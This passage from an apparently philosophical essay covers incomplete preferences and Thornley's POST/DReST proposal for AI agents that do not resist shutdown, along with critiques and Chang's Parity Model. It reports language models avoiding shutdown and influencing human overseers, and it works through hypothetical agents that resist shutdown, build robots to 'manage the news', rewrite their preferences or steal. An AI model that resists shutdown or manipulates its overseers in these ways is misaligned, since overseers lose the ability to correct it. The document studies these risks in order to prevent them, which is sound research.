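Thornley added that even a farsighted designer may gain nothing. Suppose that an agent has a gap between A and B, and that two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, an improved A. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, an improved B. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. If it chooses A with probability *p*, it misses an improvement on what it chose with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so making the agent always choose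 A, or always choose B, doesn't help. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, the designer can lower the chance of a miss to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. But this isn't a reason to favour B itself, since the designer would have chosen A if the odds were reversed.

Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble and apply his rule to gambles. This answer seems to defeat the claim that the need to avoid losses will drive capable agents to complete their preferences. But Thornley acknowledged the remaining worry that such an agent would have no objection to completing them either.

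### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, set out to prove that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences without missing sure gains or accepting sure losses. (A different Petersen wrote *Machines learning values*.) He assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, not that they are transitive. That is, if x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₙ, then xₙ is not strictly preferred to x₁.

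His rule starts from a stricter version of maximality, which he takes from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first removes every option it likes less than another. It then removes any option it finds exactly as good as one it has removed. For example, if it prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a gap between A and C, ordinary maximality permits both A and C, but the stricter version permits only A. The two versions agree whenever preferences are transitive.

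Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. He calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. At any point *n*, the agent may follow a plan if:

- (a) the plan passes the stricter version of maximality among the plans still available at *n*, and
- (b) no other plan that passes (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

The result for the trader who has swapped her egg for the album is the same as under Thornley's rule. Buying the egg back for a dollar passes (a) but fails (b), because the album was an acceptable outcome at the start and the egg minus a dollar was not.

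Petersen's first six results concern sure losses and missed gains. Below, D(*n*) is the set of plans his rule permits at point *n*, and *n*′ is the next point on the way.

| Result | Assumptions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent knows what each choice offers but doesn't look ahead, and uses only the stricter maximality | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss |
| 2 | It knows all the offers and makes a new plan at each step | A plan is in D(*n*) exactly when the rest of it is in D(*n*′), so the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had |
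| 3 | As in 2, but with chance events whose probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | The same agreement between D(*n*) and D(*n*′) |
| 4 | It knows all the offers and reasons backward from the last, using only the stricter maximality | It may still miss a sure gain |
| 5 | As in 4, but with Petersen's rule | It always reaches an outcome that was acceptable at the start |
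| 6 | As in 5, but with chance events, whose probabilities may depend on its later plans | The same agreement between D(*n*) and D(*n*′) |

Results 3 and 6 also assume that the agent values a plan by averaging over its possible outcomes, and that its preferences between plans don't change along the way. A resolute agent avoids these losses even more simply, by sticking to its first plan.

These theorems count against the claim that gaps must leave an agent worse off. The agent they describe doesn't learn what to value, because it ends with the preferences it started with. According to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Petersen has continued this project in *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*. The paper examines a possible conflict between Aumann's doubts about completeness and the common view that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time.

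### Whether choices narrow over time

An agent that follows Petersen's rule might still be subject to trammelling, in which earlier choices narrow later ones. In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows its future choices, or is uncertain about them but has considered all the possibilities. The trader refuses to pay for the egg once she has the album, but paying for it was never acceptable to her, so the swap didn't remove any acceptable option. Petersen and Chen compare this with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. The mule was free to go either way, even though anyone can predict where it will end up once it has set off toward the hay.

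Wentworth objected that this only moves all the narrowing to the start. The agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. The fact that other plans were once open helps little if the agent's later behavior is what matters, as in proposals to keep AI systems willing to shut down.

Petersen answered that no complete ranking would predict the agent's other choices. Suppose the agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. Offered A, A+ and B, it may take A+ or B, as it might if it were indifferent between those two. But if the offer is A+, B and B+, an agent indifferent between A+ and B would have to take B+, while this agent may still take A+.

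Wentworth seems right about the behavior we would see while the agent carries out a single plan. Petersen is right that this doesn't tell us what the agent would do if it started again with different offers, since it may choose differently the next time.

The narrowing is real when an agent gets an offer it had never considered. Suppose the trader chooses the album over the egg and thinks the matter is closed. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap her album for the egg minus a dollar. She has never compared all three options, and she has no preference between the two now open to her. But if she extends Petersen's rule to cover everything she has ever been able to choose, she will reliably keep the album, because she could have had the egg without losing the dollar. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

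He proves three limits on it, all for cases without chance events:

- If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, its choice among the outcomes it had found acceptable stays as open as before.
- If its preferences are transitive, its choice also stays open among outcomes that it can't compare with one another, as long as there is nothing at all that it prefers to any of them.
- If it can sort all outcomes into classes, so that it can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes, its choice stays open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

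The third limit protects less than it may seem to. Suppose the trader can compare two offers of the egg with different sums of money, and likewise two offers of the album, but can never compare an egg with an album. If nobody could ever add more than $5 to either, her choice between the egg plus $5 and the album plus $5 will always stay open. But her earlier choices could rule out offers with less money, and those may be the only ones she ever gets.

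Many ordinary gaps don't fit this pattern. John and David like both mushroom and anchovy pizza more than cheese, but they can't compare mushroom with anchovy, so their options don't divide into separate classes. Neither do the career-chooser's, since she can't rank law against the clarinet but would prefer law if it paid enough. Petersen himself says the important question is whether gaps close "in a way that matters", and that the answer depends on the particular preferences and choices.

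### Three pairs who always order pepperoni

An agent can act as if it had filled a gap in its preferences without having a new preference. For example, three pairs of friends might each order pepperoni whenever they have the choice, though each pair, like John and David, once had no ranking between pepperoni and anchovy.

In the first pair, the friend who used to love anchovies has read that anchovy boats also drown dolphins, and thinks this is a good reason not to buy them. In the second, he still likes anchovy best but is keeping to a contract. In the third, the two friends turned down an anchovy pizza with a free drink earlier in the evening, and they now follow a rule against accepting an anchovy pizza without the drink.

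A waiter who watched the pairs for one evening couldn't tell them apart, but different things would change their behaviour. The third pair might order anchovy tomorrow, when they start afresh. The second pair would go back to disagreeing if the contract ended, and would want new terms if they expected different offers. The friend in the first pair would avoid anchovies even when eating alone, and would start buying them again if he found out the boats harmed no dolphins. Only he has a new preference, and he formed it in response to a reason that bears on anchovies, one he could have overlooked or got wrong. If the dolphins' deaths do count against buying the fish, he has learned something moral.

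The rule that binds the third pair depends on the order in which offers arrived, while a contract depends on expected offers and on bargaining. Suppose, for example, that Sartre's student is a committee, with one part that puts his mother first and another that puts France first. Both prefer a safe crossing to a dangerous one, but together they have no ranking between staying and either crossing. Under a contract like John and David's, the part that favours France sometimes lets him give up a dangerous crossing to stay at home, and the part that favours his mother sometimes lets him leave by a safe route. If smugglers began to offer many more safe crossings, he would have to refuse a larger share of them to keep the deal balanced, even though his mother's need for him and France's would be the same as before.

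The terms also depend on who can hold out longer. In the made-up pizza example, any value of *q* between 1/8 and 1/2 leaves both men at least as well off as they would be without a contract. John gains nothing at 1/8, and David gains nothing at 1/2. Soares grants that the members' utilities alone can't settle which deal they should make, so they also need some view about what is fair.

David could learn from bargaining if he realised that he was demanding too much of John, who is too hungry to refuse. This would teach him something about how to treat John, but not whether pepperoni is better than anchovy. It is less clear that one part of the student can treat another unfairly, since the parts aren't people. Bargaining could also lead to learning indirectly, if David asked why John disliked anchovies so much and heard about the dolphins for the first time.

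A contract can also turn into a preference. Wentworth and Lorell allow for an agent that rewrites its preferences instead of binding itself, which would leave no contract to cancel. Something similar may happen gradually in people, since the experiments on choice suggest that they come to like what they have chosen somewhat more. After ten years of keeping to the deal, David might sincerely prefer pepperoni and order it even if John had moved away. But unless he had noticed something he had missed about the two pizzas, his taste would have drifted.

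## Agents built never to rank earlier against later shutdown

Elliott Thornley, who argued that agents can safely have gaps in their preferences, has proposed building AI agents with gaps that must never close. Whatever else these agents came to value, they would have no preference about when people shut them down. David's gap is different, because it hardly matters if he comes to prefer pepperoni.

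### Why an agent might resist shutdown

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements for an agent: it should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. These requirements are hard to meet together because an agent can usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running. Nate Soares and colleagues posed a similar problem in 2015.

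Designers could try to make an agent want exactly what people want, or train it never to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley thinks both are worth trying but either may fail. Trainers can reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, and an agent can learn something other than what they meant to reward. It may also behave well in training only so that nobody changes its goals. He therefore wants a further defence that would work even if the agent's goals turned out badly.

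An agent with complete preferences tends to have a reason to hasten or delay its own shutdown. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and is indifferent between earning $5 before an early shutdown and earning $10 before a late one. If the late option rises to $11, the agent prefers it and has a reason to delay shutdown. If the late option falls to $9, the agent prefers the early one and has a reason to bring shutdown about, perhaps by misbehaving until someone presses the button. The agent lacks a reason to interfere only if it values the two options exactly equally.

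Other proposals try to avoid this too. Designers might make an agent believe that shutdown is impossible, but it could discover the truth or adopt other false beliefs to fit this one. They might give it the goal of shutting down and make it work to earn shutdown, but it could then misbehave to get shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

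### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, revised 2026), Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown. The money-making agent would prefer $6 to $5 before an early shutdown, and $11 to $10 before a late one, but would have no preference between any trajectory that ends early and any that ends late.

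The career-chooser would prefer law if it paid enough, but an agent that satisfies POST never forms a preference between earlier and later shutdown, however much either option improves. It would have no preference between earning $1 before an early shutdown and earning $1 million before a late one.

Thornley uses "preference" to mean a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. This definition wouldn't work for people, who may always pick the same one of two unranked options out of habit. But it gives designers something they can train and observe.

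Thornley argues that an agent like this need not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a capable agent in the outside world chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to different trajectories. Shutdown might come early even if the agent resists, and late even if it doesn't. If the agent ever gave some trajectory length a probability of zero, no later evidence could make it reconsider, and it might accept absurd bets against that length. He concludes that a competent agent gives every length at least a small probability whatever it does. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then lotteries over the same lengths, and POST lets the agent have preferences between such lotteries.

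### From POST to ignoring the chance of shutdown

POST alone doesn't determine those preferences. Thornley derives them with further conditions, most of which he expects competent agents to meet without special training.

| Result | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| The agent has preferences only between lotteries over the same lengths. | *Negative Dominance*: it prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the one to some possible trajectory of the other. *Acyclicity*: its preferences never go in a circle. *Non-Arbitrariness*: if it has any preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it prefers a lottery that is very likely to turn out better and certain not to turn out worse. |
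| *Neutrality*: it never pays to shift probability between lengths. | *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*: if it has no preference among some results, it prefers not to pay to change their chances. |
| It never resists shutdown where resisting is costly. | *Maximality*, with random choice among the permitted options. *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*: for each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is better at one length and at least as good at every length. |
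| *Neutrality+*: it maximises expected utility while ignoring the chances of different lengths. | Standard expected-utility preferences, without gaps, within each length. *The Ramsey Yardstick*: a way of putting gains at different lengths on a common scale. *Transitivity*. A weak independence condition, by which mixing in the same third lottery does not disturb indifference. |

Non-Arbitrariness has a surprising consequence. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and that being better in two of them counts as "very likely to turn out better". The agent compares these lotteries:

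| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

Each lottery beats the next by at least a dollar in two states, and F beats A in the same way. In the remaining state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. Non-Arbitrariness would therefore make the agent's preferences circular, unless it has no preferences between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap. Thornley shows that adding more states extends the argument to stricter readings of "very likely".

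He defends the condition about costly shifts with an example. A shop gives away an ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You wouldn't pay the shop assistant a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference between early and late trajectories wouldn't give anything up to make late ones more likely. This is plausible, but it assumes that an agent trained to choose at random will also behave in the other ways we expect of someone who doesn't mind which flavour she gets.

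An example with made-up numbers shows what Neutrality does. An agent's short trajectory is worth 5 and its long one 10. If the agent allows shutdown, each trajectory has a 0.5 chance of happening. If it resists, the chance of the long one rises to 0.9, but resisting lowers the value of both trajectories by 1.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the trajectory is short | 5 | 4 |
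| Value if the trajectory is long | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of the long trajectory | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with fixed, equal weights on the two lengths | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Score with both lengths on one scale, weighted by their chances | 7.5 | 8.5 |

With fixed weights, the agent allows shutdown. The weights needn't be equal, because resisting is 1 unit worse at each trajectory length and therefore 1 unit worse overall. But if the agent fills the gap in its preferences by counting the long trajectory as 5 units better than the short one, raising the long trajectory's chance by 0.4 is worth 2 units. This outweighs the 1 unit lost by resisting, so the agent resists.

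Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which each option is better at a different length. For example, the agent might earn $1 at once, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Neutrality+ adds up the values at each length. Earning the dollar at once scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In general, it chooses X over Y when

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of X given a trajectory of length *l*, and the sum runs over the possible lengths. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the chance of that length given its choice. Designers can make the agent act as if early shutdown were unlikely by training it to count an extra dollar for less in short trajectories than in long ones.

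Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does can affect her chance of dying at any moment. If an early death were unlikely, she would still save for the future, but she wouldn't pay for protection. The agent doesn't need to share this false belief, because it can know that resisting shutdown would keep it running and still not care.

According to the proof, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over all lotteries with the same possible lengths. Thornley thinks the agent will face only such lotteries outside training, so it would have no gaps in its preferences between the options it meets there. The gaps lie between trajectories it chose among in training, and they matter later because they make the agent ignore the chance of shutdown.

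Such an agent may still resist shutdown in unusual cases. One that wants paperclips could by chance build a factory on top of the only shutdown button, so Thornley suggests having several buttons. An agent might also take surviving after resisting as a sign that it is powerful and could expect to make more paperclips. If allowing shutdown scores 1 when shutdown comes early and 3 when it comes late, but resisting scores 0 and 10, an agent following Neutrality+ would resist. Thornley replies that surviving after barely resisting would be an even better sign of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

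### Training agents to choose lengths at random

In Thornley, Roman and colleagues' *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), simple agents moved around a small grid and collected coins. Each run ended after four steps unless the agent entered a square that delayed shutdown by four more steps. The agent could reach a coin worth 3 only in the longer run, and the best coin it could reach in the shorter run was worth 2.

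An ordinary reward would teach the agent always to press the delay button. The researchers instead used Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, which pays less for choosing a length the agent has already chosen often. Runs come in a series, and in run *i* the reward for a coin worth *c* is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length in the series, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, choosing the long one again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved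 that the agent does best over a series by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as much as that length allows.

Agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 on a measure of how randomly they chose between lengths, where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. Ordinary agents scored 0.20. DReST agents collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they chose, and ordinary agents collected 94%. Both kinds of agent needed about the same number of runs to learn to collect coins.

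The researchers also tested what happens when trainers don't know how much an agent could earn at each length. They stopped dividing by *m* and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The randomness score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. So the rewards don't have to match exactly, though an agent would still learn to favour one length if the difference were large enough.

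These agents learned a table of moves for a single grid at a time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With two standard training methods, DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected about 74% of what was available on the new grids, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from learning the training grids too closely.

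They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task with five possible answers. On 1,000 new prompts, it pressed the delay button and took the larger coin 436 times, and left the button alone and took the smaller coin 564 times. It never chose a worse answer for either length. Its randomness score on individual prompts averaged 0.97, so it wasn't just pressing the button on some prompts and leaving it alone on others. But the new prompts differed from the training prompts only in coin values and answer order.

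Another test, closer to the shutdown problem, used 100 prompts in which the model could influence a human overseer. Doing so had a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. The alternative kept the oversight and did better at each length. An ordinarily trained model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, while the DReST model did so 47% of the time.

This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent should never have chosen to influence the overseer. A rate of 47% is about what one would expect if the model were still choosing at random. The crucial step in Thornley's argument is that agents that choose between lengths at random will also refuse to give anything up to change the chances of each length. This result suggests that the model did not clearly behave that way. Cullen and colleagues say they have yet to test whether agents trained this way satisfy Neutrality+.

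### Whether the gap could close by itself

Trammelling might undo the design even if training worked. Under Thornley's rule about options already turned down, an agent that had refused $6 with an early shutdown would always choose $10 with a late shutdown over $5 with an early one, as if it preferred to keep running.

Thornley tentatively replies that trammelling can settle a choice between unranked options but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. In the worked example, the agent has no ranking between the short and long trajectories, but it prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it. An earlier choice could change this preference only if the agent had first been certain how long each trajectory would last and had later become uncertain, which can't happen if it updates its beliefs on evidence in the standard way. The reply works well where resisting is worse at every length,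 but not in the unusual cases where resisting can benefit the agent.

An agent might also arrange for shutdown to come in some circumstances and not in others, much as John and David did with their contract. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". In Thornley's example, an agent is about to get either bad or good news, with equal probability. After bad news, it will earn $2 in total and shut down late. After good news, it has an 80% chance of shutting down early with $2 and a 20% chance of shutting down late with $5. It could reverse those chances by building a robot now to resist shutdown after good news.

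| | Average if shutdown is early | Average if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Free robot | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot costing $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The robot makes late shutdown a better sign about earnings, so the agent builds the robot if it is free. The agent wouldn't pay $1 for it but, by the same calculation, would pay any price below about 42 cents. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but expects people to make such schemes expensive. He also thinks the agent would choose the cheapest scheme, which would usually be easy to notice. A very capable agent might still find a cheap scheme that nobody noticed.

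The same feature gives the agent a motive to change its own preferences. Neutral agents violate the full version of the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third lottery into two others should never reverse a preference between them. Gustafsson constructs a money pump against agents that violate this axiom. Thornley grants that a neutral agent might rewrite its preferences to escape such a pump and begin to resist shutdown. He expects rewriting to be difficult, to have drawbacks for the agent, and usually to be visible. If he is right, the gap will probably remain in practice, but the proof does not guarantee this.

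### Whether the design costs too much

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the danger is well enough established to justify such a design. Thornley's theorem about complete preferences describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down. An urgent request would be evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an agent that cared at all about what people want might then prefer to stop. Similarly, when Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting, the dog would rather eat it but drops it when asked.

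Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But none of the tasks involved serious harm, and researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to comply.

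These points count against assuming that capable agents will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They count less against taking a precaution, since Thornley intends POST for cases in which designers have failed to make an agent care about what people want. A precaution that is unlikely to be needed can still be worthwhile, depending on its drawbacks.

Thorstad thinks neutrality has a serious drawback. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that it could achieve more by running for longer. However valuable designers made the coins in the longer run, the agent would still choose the shorter run half the time.

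Thornley describes a similar case in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing leaves you $10 better off whether or not someone smashes the windshield, but you should pay if paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. He points out that this is true only because you prefer an intact windshield. The POST agent has no such preference for a longer trajectory, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but its user may still prefer a longer trajectory.

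Thornley's own example shows how much the user could lose. An agent can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Stealing brings in $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals. But working would earn the user $100 on average, and stealing only $3. Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is reassuring if the theft is small and someone notices it, but retraining can't undo harm the agent has already done.

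### What such an agent could learn

POST leaves an agent free to learn about most moral questions. Suppose an agent looks after an elderly man at home and doesn't rank giving him bad news tonight against letting him sleep. Neither choice affects when it will shut down. If it realises that he would want to speak to his daughter before she leaves the country, and so comes to prefer telling him, it has filled a gap in its preferences by moral learning.

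The proof of Neutrality+ assumes that the agent has already filled all such gaps, but the proof of Neutrality doesn't. So an agent could be neutral about shutdown while it is still working out its values.

When people retrain a thieving agent to avoid theft, the reasons for the change are theirs, not the agent's, and the same methods could have made an honest agent steal. An agent with a fixed utility function would count the rewriting of its values as a loss and might resist being shut down for retraining. POST removes this obstacle, because a neutral agent will not give anything up to prevent the shutdown. People can then act on what they have learned about the agent's values, whether or not the agent has learned anything.

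Suppose that people have scheduled the care agent to shut down at midnight, and at five to twelve the man starts struggling to breathe. A neutral agent would call an ambulance, since this helps however long the agent keeps running. But suppose the ambulance will take an hour, and he will die unless someone keeps his airway open. A trajectory that lasts until one o'clock and saves him is surely better than one that ends at midnight and doesn't. If the agent came to prefer the longer trajectory because it would save his life, it would have responded to a real moral reason, on a question it could have got wrong.

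Valuing the two lengths on one scale would also have broken the design, because the agent would then give something up to delay shutdown, as in the worked example. The agent lacks a preference between the lengths because POST rules one out, however good the reason for it, and not because the choice is hard, as it was for the student choosing between his mother and the war. "Neither is better" would be false here as a view about what matters.

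Levi objected to people who insist, before inquiring, that two options are incommensurable. POST deliberately builds this obstacle to inquiry into an agent by keeping it from ranking earlier against later shutdown. A president shows similar restraint when she leaves office at the end of her term despite believing, perhaps correctly, that the country would do better if she stayed. But she can see why a country shouldn't let leaders decide this for themselves, while an agent trained with DReST need not understand any such reason for its restraint.

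But there is a good argument for the restraint. Almost any goal, whether saving patients or making paperclips, would lead an agent to conclude that it should keep running, so the conclusion is poor evidence that the agent has learned anything. Its overseers may also be unable to check its reasons. They can still shut down and correct an agent that is wrong about when to tell the man his news, but one that wrongly concludes it should keep running may not let them.

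As long as people can't reliably tell these cases apart, preventing an agent from ranking earlier against later shutdown seems worth the loss of some correct moral judgements. The restriction would be harder to justify if people could check the agent's reasons well, or if early shutdown often led to deaths. People could also reduce the loss by letting the care agent finish handling an emergency before the midnight shutdown takes effect.

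The agent might not have to give up the judgement. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent could judge that it would be better to run until one o'clock without preferring it, as long as it did nothing to bring this about. Olsson's doubts about commitments that don't affect conduct apply here, since a judgement the agent never acted on would amount to little learning. But if the agent also valued honesty, it could give its view when someone asked. Nobody has yet shown that training can keep such a judgement separate from the motive to act on it. If training can do this, the agent could explain to the man's family why it should keep running, and they could decide whether to give it another hour.

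## AI systems that recognise hard choices and hand them back to people

The care agent could let the man's family decide whether it should run past midnight. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang argues that AI systems should hand back a much wider class of decisions. If a machine chooses on someone's behalf and the options are on a par, it should recognise this and get a person to decide.

### Asking the hiring committee

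Chang calls her design the Parity Model. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, to build simplified versions of it. One application is recruitment. Suppose a hospital uses a system to rank applicants for a nursing job, and one applicant has more experience while another is better with frightened patients. An ordinary system would put one of them first or call it a tie. Chang's system would flag the choice, ask the hiring committee which values matter most, and use the answer to adjust how it ranks later applicants as well.

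How the committee chose determines whether the system should adjust its rankings. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang said that committing to an option makes it more valuable, while drifting into it leaves it on a par with the others. So if the committee commits itself to patients' comfort, the system should put similar applicants first next time. If the members pick the second nurse because it is late on a Friday, the system should record the appointment and leave its rankings alone.

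Both cases produce the same appointment, so the system would have to ask the members whether they had committed themselves. They might not know, since Chang thinks people can commit themselves without noticing.

The system can be wrong about what the committee values, for instance by mistaking a drift for a commitment, so it can learn something. But it learns only about the committee, as someone running a survey would. On Chang's account, the members have created a reason, so their new ranking is not a discovery. They could still discover something if the flag led them to look again. A member might reread some complaints and realise that frightened patients had been hiding their pain from brusque nurses. The committee would then have learned that the two applicants were not on a par.

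Chang accepts that a machine might predict how people would commit themselves, but she thinks it should still ask them, because a prediction does not create the reason that a commitment would. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares AI systems with well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be a good one, but the child has not decided what kind of person to be. This is a strong argument against letting a machine choose someone's career, but it is weaker for the hospital, where patients and applicants have more at stake in the appointment than the committee members do.

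Chang's team is also developing an app for personal decisions. It would detect a hard choice, take the user through the values involved and ask her what commitments she might make to settle it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that AI can help people commit themselves in this way, but also describes a person who talks to a language model about two options and realises that one suits her needs better. The app would need to distinguish discoveries like hers from commitments. It could also cause the commitments it was meant to draw out. An irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for a keyboard, so the wording of the app's questions might influence what they commit to.

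### Why a score or a shortlist can't reveal a gap

The Parity Model requires a machine that can tell when a choice is hard. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't do this, and calls this inability the Identification Problem. The problem concerns preferential gaps in general, whether or not Chang is right that some of them come from parity.

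Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. On made-up scores for affordability and architecture, Lisbon gets (8, 5) and Barcelona gets (4, 9). The table also includes Lisbon with a cheaper flight, (8.5, 5), and Barcelona with some of its main sights closed, (4, 7).

| Weight on affordability | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon, cheaper flight | Barcelona, sights closed |
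|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |

Most systems that pursue several goals combine them into a weighted sum. Engineers who design self-driving cars, for example, give weights to safety, comfort and progress, and the car takes the route with the best total. Like any single utility function, a single weight ranks every pair of options. At 0.5 the two cities come out equal, and at any other weight one ranks higher.

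The other common method is to list the Pareto front, which contains every option that no other option matches or beats on all goals. Two options can both be on the front even when the choice between them is easy. Lisbon and Barcelona are both on it, and they stay there when the sights close and Lisbon wins at all three weights, because Barcelona still has the better architecture. In Wang's more extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on the front, because preventing the Holocaust doesn't provide cake. The front also can't distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. A basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges are both on the front, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or can't rank them.

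Pareto fronts are still useful for ruling options out. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They compared the policies on total deaths, differences in access between regions and how far the organs travelled, then left policymakers to choose among those that no other policy beat on every count. This narrowed the choice, but it didn't show which of the remaining comparisons were hard.

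Measures of a model's uncertainty don't solve the problem, because a system that gives each city a 50% chance of being chosen may be indifferent, ignorant or unable to rank them. Wang thinks that when a language model describes a choice as hard, it is predicting what people would say about the choice, not weighing the options itself.

### Reward models that must agree

Wang suggests building an agent with several reward models, each scoring options with slightly different weights. The agent prefers one option to another only if all the models rank them that way. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking.

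The three weights in the table can serve as the jury. They rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, so the agent reports a hard choice. The rankings still differ with the cheaper flight, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. Once the sights close, Lisbon ranks higher under all three weights and the agent prefers it. If someone offers the agent the same Lisbon hotel twice at the same price, the two offers tie under all three weights and the agent is indifferent.

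This is the set of utility functions that decision theorists already use to represent incomplete preferences. The problem can therefore plausibly be solved, although Wang does not test the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score. Someone also has to choose the weights. Wang wants weights that would be reasonable to use, not guesses about one correct weight. But a jury of guesses would produce the same disagreement, as language models did when their answers about city populations behaved like a mixture of rankings.

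Chang thinks the way options compare can make it permissible to toss a coin when people are uncertain, when the options are incomparable or when it is vague which is better, but never when they are on a par. The reward models would disagree in all four cases, so Chang's system could not determine from their disagreement alone whether it needed to ask anyone.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), raise a different difficulty, which is that parity is not transitive. For example, Barcelona may be on a par with both versions of Lisbon even though one version is better than the other. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that a machine would need complicated training data about pairs of options. The table suggests a simpler way, since the machine can work out all of these relations from scores for each option and a few weights.

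Their other objection is that a hard choice can return after a commitment. Suppose the traveller commits herself to saving money, and the system adds a point to Lisbon's score at every weight. Lisbon now scores at least 7.2 and always beats Barcelona. Then another Gaudí house opens and raises Barcelona's architecture score to 9.5. Barcelona now wins with 7.3 at a weight of 0.4, but Lisbon wins by 7.8 to 6.2 at 0.6, so the choice is hard again. The system could ask the user each time this happened, but a delivery robot that often stopped to phone its user would not be very autonomous. People also face new hard choices after they commit themselves, so this seems to be a practical drawback of the design rather than a flaw in the idea of commitment.

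### Defer, pick or resolve

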